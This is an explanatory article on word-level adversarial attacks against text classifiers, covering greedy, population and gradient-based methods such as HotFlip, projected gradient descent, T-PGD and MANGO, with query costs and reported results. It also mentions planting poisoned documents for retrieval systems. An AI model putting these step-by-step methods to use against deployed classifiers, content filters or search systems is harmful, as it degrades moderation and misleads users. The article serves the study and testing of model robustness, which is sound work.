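# Finding word-level adversarial text by optimisation over embeddings

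## What is a word-level attack, and why can it take thousands of queries?

A word-level adversarial attack replaces a few words in a text so that a machine-learning model misjudges it while a human reader would not. Most research on these attacks targets text classifiers, the models that sort reviews into positive and negative, filter spam or flag hate speech. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) attack a classifier that decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Given "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" and "A runner wants to head for the finish line", the classifier answered with 86% confidence that the first implied the second. When "racer" replaced "runner" in the second sentence, the answer changed to "contradiction" with 43% confidence, the highest of the three labels.

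*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) sorts attacks by whether they alter characters, words or whole sentences. Swapping words leaves no misspellings and usually keeps the structure of the sentence, but the attack is valid only if the correct label stays the same. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that identifies gender. Changing "she" to "he" changes the model's answer, but it also changes the correct answer, so the attack is not valid.

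### What the attacker can see

The victim model is the model that the attacker tries to mislead. Each query sends it one text and returns one answer, and the number of queries is the usual measure of an attack's efficiency. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, estimate that one adversarial text costs $0.50 to $1 on a commercial cloud service, assuming 1,000 queries. They add that so many queries would look suspicious to whoever runs the victim model.

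A model of this kind first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from its vocabulary. BERT, the 2018 Google language model that many of these experiments attack, keeps most words whole and breaks rare ones into pieces. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers (768 in the smaller standard version of BERT), and all later processing acts on those numbers. The classifier in the runner example was much simpler than BERT. It added up the embeddings of each sentence's words before comparing the two sentences, so the swap changed one embedding in a sum. Two words can mean nearly the same thing to a reader and still have embeddings far enough apart to change the result.

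The loss is a number that measures how badly the model's answer fits the correct label. A common choice is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. This loss is near zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Training lowers the loss, while an attacker tries to raise it. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each number in the input embeddings changed slightly. A backward pass computes the whole gradient by working from the loss back through the layers to the embeddings, and it takes only a small multiple of the computation needed to produce one answer.

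Whether an attacker can use any of this depends on access. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) sorts attacks by what the victim model gives away, and the usual division has three settings:

- In a white-box attack the attacker can compute gradients of the victim model, normally because they have a copy of it.
- In a score-based attack (many papers say "soft-label") the attacker sees the probability of each class, such as the 86% above, but no gradients.
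- In a hard-label attack the attacker sees only the predicted class.

The hard-label setting is the most restrictive. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) formally defines the task as changing a text X with correct label y into a text X′ that the model does not label y, within limits on the share of words changed, the loss of similarity to X and the number of queries. With at most 10% of words changed, a similarity of at least 0.9 and at most 1,000 queries, a fixed sequence of three attacks changed the prediction of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model on 41% to 64% of texts, depending on the dataset. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024 and is no longer a strong model, but the result shows that the weakness is not limited to BERT-sized classifiers.

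### Too many texts to try

Zang and colleagues split a word-level attack into two steps. The attacker first lists acceptable substitutes for each word, using a thesaurus, nearby embeddings or a language model's suggestions. The attacker then searches the combinations for one that fools the victim model, and this search is the step that uses the queries.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, use the sentence "I love this movie" as an example. Suppose "love" may become "like" or "favor", and "movie" may become "film" or "picture". Each of the two words then has three options, counting the original word, so there are nine possible texts. In general, a text of n words with m candidates for each has (m + 1)^n versions, including the original. Ten words with five candidates each give about 60 million versions. For 200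 words with 50 candidates each, the number of versions has 342 digits.

Word swaps affect each other, so an attacker can't avoid searching through combinations by testing each swap alone and putting the best ones together. In one case that Liu and colleagues measured on BERT, a swap raised the probability of the wrong label by 2.9 millionths on its own and by 4.8 millionths once another swap was in place. Submodularity would rule this out, because it means that each further swap adds no more than it would have added earlier. They tested 300 texts for it and found it in one. The general form of the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. In practice, every attack uses a shortcut that may miss the best combination.

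### Greedy search

The most common shortcut is a greedy search, which finds the words that most affect the victim model's output and then changes them one at a time, choosing the best available swap for each. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a score-based attack that works as follows.

1. Query the victim model with the original text and note the probability of the correct label.
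2. Delete one word, query again and note how far that probability falls. Put the word back and repeat for every other word. The fall is the word's importance score, with an addition if the deletion alone flips the label.
3. Sort the words by score and drop function words such as "the" and "when".
4. Take the top word and collect up to 50 synonyms for it. Discard those with the wrong part of speech and those that move the sentence too far from its original meaning.
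5. Query the victim model with each remaining synonym in place. If any of them flips the label, keep the one closest in meaning to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the synonym that lowers the correct label's probability most, and go on to the next word in the ranking.

On one film review the attack turned "contrived situations" into "engineered circumstances" and "totally" into "fully", and the classifier reversed its verdict.

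*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) follows the same plan but changes both steps. It scores a word by replacing it with a mask marker instead of deleting it. It takes candidate replacements from BERT, which predicts likely words for every position from the surrounding text. The attacker runs their own copy of BERT once to get candidates for the whole text, which requires no queries. When a rare word consists of several tokens, the attack combines candidate tokens and prefers the combinations with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model.

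Ranking the words takes one query per word. To test whether this is worthwhile, Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words in film reviews but chose the words at random. BERT's accuracy under attack was 68.3%, against 11.5% with the ranking. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) found a much weaker effect in *Searching for a Search Method*. In their tests on BERT with two sets of reviews, a random order lowered the attack's success rate by between 0 and about 20 percentage points compared with ranking by deletion. The results probably differ because Jin and colleagues fixed the number of changed words, while Yoo and colleagues let the search continue through the whole text if necessary. If that is the reason, ranking mainly keeps the number of changed words small, and only sometimes determines whether the attack succeeds.

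The cost of a greedy attack is easy to count. With n words to rank, m candidates per word and k words tried before the label flips, it comes to about

queries ≈ n + m × k.

Suppose a review has 200 words. Ranking them takes 200 queries, one per word. If the attack then tries 50 candidates for each of 15 words, that adds 750 queries, for a total of 950. A greedy search without the ranking step would test every candidate for every remaining word before each swap, which would take 10,000 queries for the first swap and around 145,000 for all fifteen. A short sentence needs far fewer queries. With 20 words, and 20 candidates for each of four words, the total is 100.

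Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, describe deletion ranking as one of the most widely used methods and try to reduce the n term. They remove whole stretches of text first, then single words only within the stretch that matters most.

### Population search

Greedy search never undoes a word swap, even if the best first swap doesn't lead to a successful attack. Population methods keep many altered texts at once and combine words from them, so they can discard a bad swap, but they need more queries.

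The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues starts with 60 altered copies of the text. To make each copy, it picks a word at random, narrows that word's neighbours in embedding space to the four that best fit the context, queries the victim model with all four, and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the label the attacker wants. That probability is the copy's fitness. The search ends if the model gives any copy that label. Otherwise, the algorithm draws pairs of copies, favouring the fitter ones, and builds a child from each pair by taking every word at random from one parent or the other. It then changes a random word in each child in the same way as before. The best copy passes unchanged into the next generation, and the process repeats up to 20 times.

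Sixty copies with four candidates each make about 240 queries per generation, so a run that uses all 20 generations needs close to 5,000. This total does not depend on the number of words in the text, so the genetic algorithm compares worst with greedy search on short sentences, where ranking the words takes very few queries.

Zang and colleagues use a particle swarm instead, again with 60 members and at most 20 rounds. Each particle is a version of the text. The algorithm records the best version each particle has reached and the best that any particle has reached. In each round, a particle may copy words from either record and may also make a new substitution. Early rounds favour the particle's own record, so that the swarm spreads out, and later rounds favour the shared one. As Yoo and colleagues describe the method, a particle makes its new substitution by generating every possible single-word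 change and sampling one. If every change needs a score, a ten-word sentence with five candidates per word takes 50 queries for one particle and 3,000 for one round of the swarm.

Extra queries can raise the success rate. When Yoo and colleagues gave each method the same synonyms and no limit on queries, the swarm fooled BERT on 74.9% of Yelp reviews, compared with 54.3% for greedy search with deletion ranking. The genetic algorithm reached 62.1%, slightly below a plain greedy search without ranking. A high success rate doesn't always require a population, however. Liu and colleagues wrote a local search that can insert a swap, undo one or exchange one for another. In six of eight comparisons with population methods, it succeeded at least as often, using 3 to 23 times fewer queries.

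The figure of "thousands of queries", often quoted in papers that propose faster methods, applies to population search and to long texts. On texts of 10 to 100 words, Liu and colleagues measured averages of 63 to 128 queries for TextFooler's greedy search and 1,269 to 5,375 for population methods, though with different victim models and candidate lists. Greedy search takes thousands of queries only when the text is long. TextFooler, for example, averaged 4,403 queries against BERT on news articles of 885 words.

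### One backward pass instead

The attacker uses nearly all of these queries to find out by trial which words matter and what to change them to. An attacker with access to gradients can get much of this information from one forward and one backward pass, which give the gradient for every token's embedding. For 200 tokens with 768 numbers each, that is 153,600 rates of change.

The length of a token's gradient vector shows how sensitive the loss is to that token, so it can replace the 200 deletion queries. Yoo and colleagues ranked words by gradient length in six tests on BERT. The attack's success rate was within about three percentage points of deletion ranking in five tests and 14 points lower in the other, so Jin and colleagues' description of choosing important words as "trivial" for a white-box attacker slightly overstates how easy it is.

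The direction of the gradient shows which way to move each embedding so that the loss rises fastest. Deleting words cannot provide this information. Alzantot and colleagues considered using the gradient in 2018 and rejected it. Words are discrete, so the gradient exists only for their embeddings, and moving every word to a near neighbour in embedding space produces sentences that look odd to a reader. An attack that follows the gradient therefore has to restrict which words it changes and end on embeddings that belong to actual words.

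## How does a gradient show which word to replace?

An attack that considers only real words from the start is sure to end on one. For each word in the vocabulary, the attacker uses the gradient to estimate how much the loss would change if that word replaced the current one, rather than to move the embedding directly. All of these estimates need only one backward pass.

### The first-order estimate

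Suppose that the word at position i has the embedding e_i. Call the gradient at that position g_i. If its rate for one of the embedding's numbers is 3, raising that number by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. A word swap changes all the numbers at once, from e_i to the new word's embedding e′. To estimate the total effect, multiply each number's change by its rate and add up the results:

change in loss ≈ (e′ − e_i) · g_i.

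The dot stands for this multiply-and-add operation, the dot product. The estimate is a first-order Taylor approximation, calculated as if the loss had the same slope everywhere as at e_i. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer looks for the swap with the largest estimate. If the attacker wants one particular label, they compute the loss for that label instead and look for the most negative estimate.

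The gradient doesn't depend on the candidate word, so the attacker computes it only once. Let E be a matrix with one row for the embedding of each word in the vocabulary, and let G be a matrix with one column for the gradient at each position in the text. The product EG contains e′ · g_i for every pair of word and position. Subtracting e_i · g_i from column i then gives the estimate for every possible single swap at that position. With BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and a text of 200 tokens, there are about six million swaps. Measuring their effects exactly would take six million forward passes, where a forward pass is the model's ordinary computation of an answer from a text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, report that scoring the whole vocabulary at one position took less computation than a single forward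 pass on every model they attacked.

The subtraction matters only for comparing positions, because e_i · g_i is the same for every candidate at a given position. *CamoDocs* (2026), which plants misleading documents where a language model will retrieve them, leaves it out and picks the token with the largest e′ · g_i. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) keeps it in, because its method chooses the position and the token together. (The aim there is to alter a model's written reasoning so that other developers learn less by training on it.)

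The formula gives a second way, besides the length of the gradient, to replace the deletion queries of a greedy attack. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) estimates each token's contribution to a score by using a neutral placeholder as the replacement.

### From gradient signs to HotFlip

The idea came from the fast gradient sign method, an attack on image classifiers that changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, adapted it to a network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, with a dictionary of 10,000 words and 128 numbers per embedding. For a word in the review, they used the gradient to work out whether each of the 128 numbers should go up or down to make the current label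 less likely. They then replaced the word with the one in the dictionary whose embedding differed from the original word's in the most similar pattern of ups and downs, and repeated this with other words until the label changed.

The attack worked on all 2,000 reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. However, the network had been trained on these same reviews, and the method did nothing to preserve their meaning. For example, it replaced "I" with "Excellent" in "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night".

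If we compare only the signs, a candidate can match most of them and still barely change the few numbers that affect the loss most. The dot product accounts for both how much each number changes and how fast the loss changes with it, and *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) bases its attack on it. The paper represents a word as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per vocabulary item, with a 1 for the word in use and 0 everywhere else. Replacing word a with word b subtracts 1 from a's entry and adds 1 to b's, so the estimated change in loss is the derivative for b minus the derivative for a.

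The one-hot version and the embedding version give the same estimate, because looking up an embedding is equivalent to multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding matrix. Some later papers treat them as different estimates. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), for example, lists this among the differences between HotFlip and its successors.

HotFlip uses a beam search to change several words. It keeps a fixed number of partly altered texts, computes a new gradient for each, extends them with the most promising flips and keeps the results with the highest total estimated increase in loss. It needs new gradients because each swap changes the effect of the next. With ten texts in the beam and five flips, the search takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. The same search would take about 300 million forward passes if it measured the loss for every possible flip of a 200-word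 text with a 30,000-word vocabulary.

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip mainly for changing single characters. Its character changes made a news classifier give wrong answers with at least 0.9 confidence on more than 90% of texts. In an article about the Soweto township, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classifier's answer from "World" at 57% to "Sci/Tech" at 95%.

Swapping whole words was much harder. To preserve meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the two words to have the same part of speech and a cosine similarity above 0.8 (how closely their embeddings point in the same direction). They also did not replace function words. On sentences from film reviews, they found only 41 adversarial texts with one or two swaps, or 2% of the sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, "good" became "terrific" in a review that was scathing overall. They attribute the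 low number to their strict constraints.

### A word swap is a long step

The constraints are only part of the difficulty, because the estimate itself can be badly wrong. Take an embedding with just two numbers, e1 and e2, and suppose that the loss is

L(e) = e1 − 2·e2 − 5·e2².

The current word is at (0, 0), where the loss is 0. The loss changes with e1 at a rate of 1 everywhere. It changes with e2 at a rate of −2 − 10·e2, which is −2 at the current word, so the gradient there is (1, −2). The attacker wants to raise the loss and has two candidate replacement words.

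| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 |
| b | (−0.2, −0.4) | −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 |

The attacker relies on the estimate and picks b, which lowers the loss and makes the correct label more likely. Candidate a would have raised the loss by nearly as much as predicted. The estimate leaves out the squared term, and b is four times as far from the start as a along e2, so the error for b is 16 times as large.

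The gradient correctly indicates that the loss rises at first in the direction of b. Along the straight line from the current word to b, the loss rises for the first three eighths of the way, reaching about 0.11, then falls back to 0 at three quarters and is negative by the end. An attacker working on an image could stop at the peak, since a pixel can take almost any value. No word has an embedding at that point, so a text attacker must either go all the way to b or not move toward it.

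Real models have the same problem in hundreds of dimensions. *TaylorGAN* (2020), which uses the estimate to train a text generator, notes that the error grows with distance in embedding space. Wu and colleagues designed for this when searching for glitch tokens, which a language model cannot repeat correctly when asked. They used the gradient to estimate how uncertain the model would be about each token, but only for the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token. Their method then computes the true uncertainty for the best eight and moves to the best of those. On ten language models, it generally found fewer glitch tokens when they enlarged the neighbourhood, which they attributed to the estimate getting worse with distance. That is plausible, but earlier work had found that glitch tokens cluster in embedding space, so a search that stays close by might do well even with perfect estimates.

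Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) provide more direct evidence in *ADAPT*. They searched for short prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model from 2024. For 50 features, they drew swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and recorded which ones helped. Within this group, a token's rank made almost no difference to how often it helped, although the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. But all 1,024 were in the top half per cent of Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. When they drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, the better-ranked ones did help more often. The estimate therefore seems good enough to narrow down the vocabulary but not to identify the best token.

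Replacing words only with their near neighbours in embedding space makes the gradient's estimates of the change in loss more reliable, and often helps preserve the meaning. But these short steps also tend to change the loss less, so the attacker may need to replace more words.

### Checking a shortlist

The usual repair is to use the gradient only to draw up a shortlist, then run a real forward pass on each text in it. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, give a simple version, which they used to write prompts rather than to attack a classifier:

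1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the current text.
2. Score the whole vocabulary at one position with the estimate, and keep the k best tokens. They tried k = 10 and k = 100.
3. Put each of the k tokens into the text in turn and compute the true value with a forward pass.
4. Keep the best text and repeat.

In the two-number example, a shortlist of two is enough. The forward passes return 0.45 for a and −0.2 for b, so the attacker chooses a. Checking the shortlist adds k forward passes per step, far fewer than testing the whole vocabulary would require.

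Wallace and colleagues searched for a few words that would mislead a model when placed in front of any text. They combined a shortlist of words for each position with a beam search that ranked texts by their true loss. The words "zoning tapping fiennes" cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The search could choose any words except those on a list of sentiment words, so the result shows how well the search works but provides little evidence about attacks that must preserve meaning.

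A shortlist misses any good word that the gradient estimate ranks too low. When Cardoso and colleagues took candidates from the language model's predictions instead, many of the swaps helped despite poor estimates. The tokens with the very worst estimates were mostly punctuation and formatting. Their method therefore alternates between taking candidates from the gradient and from the model's predictions.

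Attacks on newer models still use the gradient to shortlist swaps and forward passes to check them, but with much larger budgets. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, use HotFlip's estimate to propose swaps against search systems and against reward models, which score the answers of other language models. At each step they keep 16 texts and test 16 variants of each, which takes 256 forward passes. With up to 512 steps, they can use about 131,000 forward passes on one text. They found that a model can look more robust than it is when the budget is smaller.

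### How HotFlip compares with greedy search

*TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) measures how often HotFlip succeeds on fine-tuned language models. Each attack could change up to 25% of the words. For each word, HotFlip chose from 50 candidates suggested by a language model, as in BERT-ATTACK. The paper also tests a greedy search with the same candidates. The attack success rates below are for SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews.

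| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 56.1% | 23.3% | 18.4% |
| Greedy search, same candidates | 87.8% | 91.1% | 88.5% |
| TextFooler | 82.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% |

RoBERTa and ALBERT are 2019 successors to BERT, and Hou and colleagues used large versions of both. HotFlip's 56% on BERT is far above the 2% that Ebrahimi and colleagues reported. This is probably because the 2022 test allowed more swaps and a looser choice of words, though the victim models also differed. The comparison with greedy search is more informative, since both attacks had the same candidates and perturbation budget. On RoBERTa, greedy search succeeded about four times as often as HotFlip. Errors in HotFlip's estimate probably explain much of this gap, although the two attacks also choose positions differently.

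HotFlip was not weak against RoBERTa on every task. On RTE, a small set of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, HotFlip succeeded on 70.3% of texts against RoBERTa and only 45.5% against BERT. All these figures date from 2022 and are weak evidence of how the method would do against current large models.

Hou and colleagues also criticise HotFlip because its objective does not reward fluent text. But in their tests on SST-2, HotFlip's texts had lower perplexity than those of greedy search for all three models attacked (278 versus 428 on BERT, for example), which means its texts were more ordinary. One possible reason is that HotFlip succeeded mostly on sentences that needed few changes.

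The other criticism is that HotFlip chooses one swap at a time. At each step it picks the position and word with the best estimate, so it can miss two swaps that work only in combination. A beam search helps only if the first of the two scores well enough to stay in the beam. Hou and colleagues instead propose TextGrad, an attack that optimises the positions and the words together.

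## How is a changed embedding turned back into words?

To change several words together, an attacker can let all the embeddings in a text move at once, in small steps, and look for matching words afterwards. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers. It adds a vector δ to each embedding e and starts δ at zero or at small random values. At each step it computes the gradient g of the loss at the current point, e + δ, and moves δ a short distance α in that direction. If δ is now longer than a limit ε, it shrinks δ back to length ε. In symbols,

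δ ← Π(δ + α · g / ‖g‖).

Here ‖g‖ is the length of g, and Π is the projection, which maps δ to the nearest point in a ball of radius ε. An attacker who wants to raise the loss is doing gradient ascent, although the method is still called gradient descent. The radius ε is the perturbation budget, and papers set it in different ways.

In the earlier two-number example, the loss is L(e) = e1 − 2·e2 − 5·e2², the current word is at (0, 0), word a is at (0.3, −0.1) and word b is at (−0.2, −0.4). With steps of 0.1 and ε = 0.3, PGD runs as follows.

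| Step | Embedding | Loss | Nearest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | current word |
| 1 | (0.045, −0.089) | 0.18 | current word |
| 2 | (0.112, −0.164) | 0.31 | current word |
| 3 | (0.206, −0.198) | 0.41 | a |
| 4 | (0.251, −0.164) | 0.44 | a |

Without the projection, step 4 would end at (0.306, −0.200), 0.365 from the start. The projection pulls it back to a distance of 0.3. HotFlip's estimate ranked *b* highest, but swapping in *b* lowers the loss. PGD computes a new gradient after every step, so it turns towards *a* instead, and swapping in *a* gives a true loss of 0.45.

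With ε = 0.1 the attack would have failed. The loss could still reach about 0.19, but every point in that ball is closer to the current word than to a or b, so the text and the model's answer would stay the same.

### Most perturbations match no word

Discretisation converts the continuous solution back into words. The simplest method picks, at each position, the token whose embedding is nearest to the perturbed one. Whether this changes any words depends on how far apart the token embeddings are.

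Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured these distances for all 30,522 tokens of BERT-tiny, a miniature version of BERT. They defined the distance between two embeddings as the largest difference in any single coordinate. The median token is 0.106 from its nearest neighbour, and the closest pair is 0.030 apart. A perturbation must cover at least half the distance to another token before that token can become the nearest, which is at least 0.015 for the closest pair and 0.053 for the median token. Zhang and colleagues try to prove that a model's behaviour stays the same under every perturbation up to a certain size, and the sizes they study are 0.001 to 0.002, so proofs at this scale cover no word swaps. They accept this and describe their target as continuous perturbations.

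Larger models show the same gap. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) perturbed the embeddings of Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta language model from 2024, on six tasks. They took one PGD step with ε = 0.1, then looked up the nearest token at each position by cosine similarity. The nearest token was always the original, and its similarity was at least 0.07 higher than the next candidate's.

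Such perturbations can still do a lot of damage. When Liu and colleagues tested a conventionally fine-tuned model under PGD, its average score across the tasks fell from 53.2 to 32.3. An attacker would have to feed the perturbed embeddings directly into the model to cause this drop, because converting them back to words would give the original text.

A larger perturbation can reach other tokens, but rounding to the nearest one may then undo the attack. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that the distance from an optimised embedding to the nearest real token is often greater than the error the attack can tolerate.

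### How large a perturbation is a word swap worth?

If there were a fixed conversion between word changes and embedding perturbations, an attacker could at least choose a sensible perturbation size, ε. Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) tried to find one in *PerturbScore*. For each altered text, they looked for the smallest embedding perturbation that shifts the model's output by as much as the word changes do. They raised ε from zero in steps of 0.01, ran 15 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) at each size, and stopped when the two shifts agreed to within 0.005. They discarded cases where the perturbation overshot by too much.

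They did this for news articles and for IMDB film reviews, with some words replaced at random and others by TextFooler. On the film reviews, where they changed up to 30 words, a small perturbation, with an ε of 0.2 or less, was enough to match about 90% of the random changes and 55% of TextFooler's. This ε limits the perturbation of the whole text, not of each word. A very small perturbation that follows the gradient can therefore change the output as much as many word swaps. Most of the distance a swap covers is probably in directions that hardly affect the output, which would explain why an attack can work so well on embeddings and then fail once the embeddings are turned back into words.

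The number of changed words and the similarity of the two texts are both poor guides to the equivalent ε. In a news item about Apple recalling batteries, TextFooler changed five words, and BERT's label changed from science and technology to business. Five random word changes did not change the label, yet a standard measure of sentence similarity gave the two altered texts almost the same score, 0.889 and 0.880.

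Li and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict ε from the original text with each replacement word inserted in brackets. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.95 with the measured ε, compared with 0.58 to 0.68 for the number of changed words and 0.60 to 0.77 for two measures of similarity. The comparison favours the trained model, because the similarity measures were not designed to predict damage to a classifier.

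The conversion from word changes to equivalent perturbation sizes also doesn't carry over well from one kind of text to another. A predictor trained on news and tested on random changes to film reviews had a correlation of 0.64, about the same as counting the changed words. The conversion also doesn't work in reverse, so an attacker can't use it to find words that would have the same effect as a given perturbation.

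### Decoding from inside the network

*Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses BERT's masked-language-model head, the part that fills in masked words, to choose the words. The head takes the vector at each position and scores every token in the vocabulary. Earlier research had found that it can also reconstruct the input text from hidden states, the vectors that BERT's middle layers produce, even after fine-tuning on another task.

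This has two advantages over looking up the nearest token. By the middle layers, the network has amplified the perturbation, so a small change to the embeddings is more likely to produce a different word. Each hidden state also contains information about the surrounding words, which should help the head pick a word that fits.

Their attack, T-PGD (textual projected gradient descent), takes its gradients from a BERT model that the attacker has fine-tuned as a surrogate for the victim model. It needs only the predicted label from the victim model itself.

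1. Replace one random word with a mask marker, look up the embeddings and add a little random noise.
2. Run the first m layers of the surrogate model and decode the hidden states into a text with the masked-language-model head.
3. Score how similar this text is to the original. If the text is new and more similar than every earlier candidate, send it to the victim model.
4. Stop if the victim model gives a wrong label, the similarity is above a threshold and no word has become its antonym.
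5. Otherwise, run the remaining layers, compute the gradient of the loss, update the perturbation and return to step 2 with the embeddings where they now are.

If a fixed number of steps brings no success, the search starts again with new noise.

Step 5 continues from the perturbed embeddings, even when the text that T-PGD has just tested contains different words. In the table above, the embedding is still closest to the current word after the first step. If the search went back to that word's embedding, it would start from (0, 0) again and repeat the same step forever. Continuing from the perturbed embedding lets small steps add up until they produce a new word. It also avoids the long jump that makes HotFlip's estimate unreliable, because each gradient only has to be accurate over a short step.

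The gradient is computed at an embedding that the victim model never receives, so the loss may be high there but low for the decoded text. T-PGD therefore decodes after every step and tests the resulting text, rather than relying on the loss at the end of the search.

In the published algorithm, ε limits only the vector that T-PGD adds at each step. These additions accumulate, so the embeddings can travel much further than ε. (The paper's prose describes ε as a limit around the original embedding, which would be stricter.)

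The loss in step 5 has two parts. The first measures how badly the classifier does, and the attack raises it. The second is a reconstruction loss, which measures how badly the head recovers the original text, and the attack keeps it low. Without the reconstruction loss, the search could move the hidden states to places that confuse the classifier but where the head produces nonsense.

Decoding after more layers gives texts that are closer to the original but less likely to fool the victim model. To choose a layer for each dataset, Yuan and colleagues tried the layers on 100 texts, excluded any layer whose outputs had an average similarity to the originals below 0.8, and used the remaining layer with the lowest average similarity. They chose layer 10 for SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), layer 11 for MNLI (sentence pairs like the runner example) and layer 7 for AG's News (news items on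 four topics).

### How well T-PGD works

The table gives attack success rates against BERT on 1,000 texts from each dataset, with the average similarity to the original text in brackets.

| Dataset | T-PGD | BERT-ATTACK | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.0% (0.92) | 90.4% (0.81) | 85.4% (0.81) |
| MNLI | 94.0% (0.92) | 87.7% (0.87) | 72.3% (0.83) |
| AG's News | 94.5% (0.75) | 81.3% (0.84) | 88.7% (0.81) |

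T-PGD also had the highest success rate against three other models of similar size, although its lead over BERT-ATTACK against one of them, XLNet, was only 0.03 percentage points on SST-2. Each result comes from a single run, so a lead that small is not evidence that T-PGD is better. On AG's News, T-PGD's texts against BERT were less similar to the originals than those from the other two attacks, so part of its advantage there may come from changing the text more.

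Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time. These results are for BERT on SST-2.

| Version | Success rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 97.0% | 0.92 |
| No random mask at the start | 92.2% | 0.91 |
| Random noise in place of gradients | 47.5% | 0.79 |
| No reconstruction loss | 100% | 0.79 |

The noise had the same mean and variance as the gradient-based perturbations, so the direction of the gradient accounts for about half of the attack's successes. Following the gradient also keeps the text closer to the original. But noise alone succeeded a surprising 47% of the time, because decoding scrambled hidden states often changes enough words in a short sentence to flip a two-way classifier. A success rate for this kind of attack therefore means little without a noise baseline.

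Without the reconstruction loss, the attack reached a 100% success rate, but the text deteriorated. The average increase in perplexity rose from 344 to 876, and the attack added 1.45 grammar errors per text instead of 0.62. Giving the reconstruction loss more weight at first raised similarity but lowered the success rate. Beyond a certain point, both fell.

Even the full attack produces some strange text. It turned "the movie bounces all over the map" into "the movie bounce & all over & map", and a "high school film project" into a "unique school film project". In an item about iTunes, "ipod owners can download" became "dar norman can reach". The head has learned a lot about which words go together, but it has to decode hidden states that the attack has pushed away from normal ones. Human judges gave the original label to only 68% of a sample of T-PGD's texts, compared with 92% of unaltered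 sentences, so some of its successes are not valid attacks.

One possible improvement is to train a decoder specifically for this job. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) did so in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, for search systems that match queries to documents by comparing their embeddings. On documents from a collection it wasn't trained on, their decoder recovered about 99% of tokens from the final hidden states of most of the systems they tried. Their goal, the reverse of T-PGD's, was to produce a nonsensical document that the search system treats like a real one. They therefore trained a small network to change as many tokens as possible while keeping the hidden states close to the original.

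Compared with a HotFlip attack on the same system, the method took about two minutes per document instead of eight and a half on one dataset, and its documents had a perplexity of 189 instead of 6,033. HotFlip got its documents into the top ten results more often on all six datasets (68% of queries against 43% on the same dataset, for example), though Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues judge the two about equally effective. Decoding may explain the gap, since HotFlip works with real tokens throughout. The 99% accuracy is for unperturbed documents, so it doesn't show how much of an attack's effect survives decoding.

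### Fixing the tokens one at a time

Looking up the nearest token and decoding with a head both convert the whole text at once. Each position then adds a rounding error, and the optimiser cannot adjust the other positions to compensate. MANGO, a white-box attack from *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far* (Gaiński and Bałazy, 2023), avoids this by converting one token at a time and continuing to optimise the rest.

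MANGO gives each position a probability distribution over the vocabulary instead of adding a vector to its embedding. The model receives the average of all token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. The attack minimises a single loss, which is lower when the model answers wrongly and the text is fluent and similar to the original. It first optimises the whole text for 100 steps. Then it picks one position, fixes it to an actual token and optimises the others again to compensate. It repeats this until every position holds an actual token, with half as many optimisation steps each time to limit computation.

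MANGO first fixes the positions where the probabilities are most spread out (where their entropy is highest). It therefore makes the most damaging conversions early, while many other positions can still change to compensate for the error.

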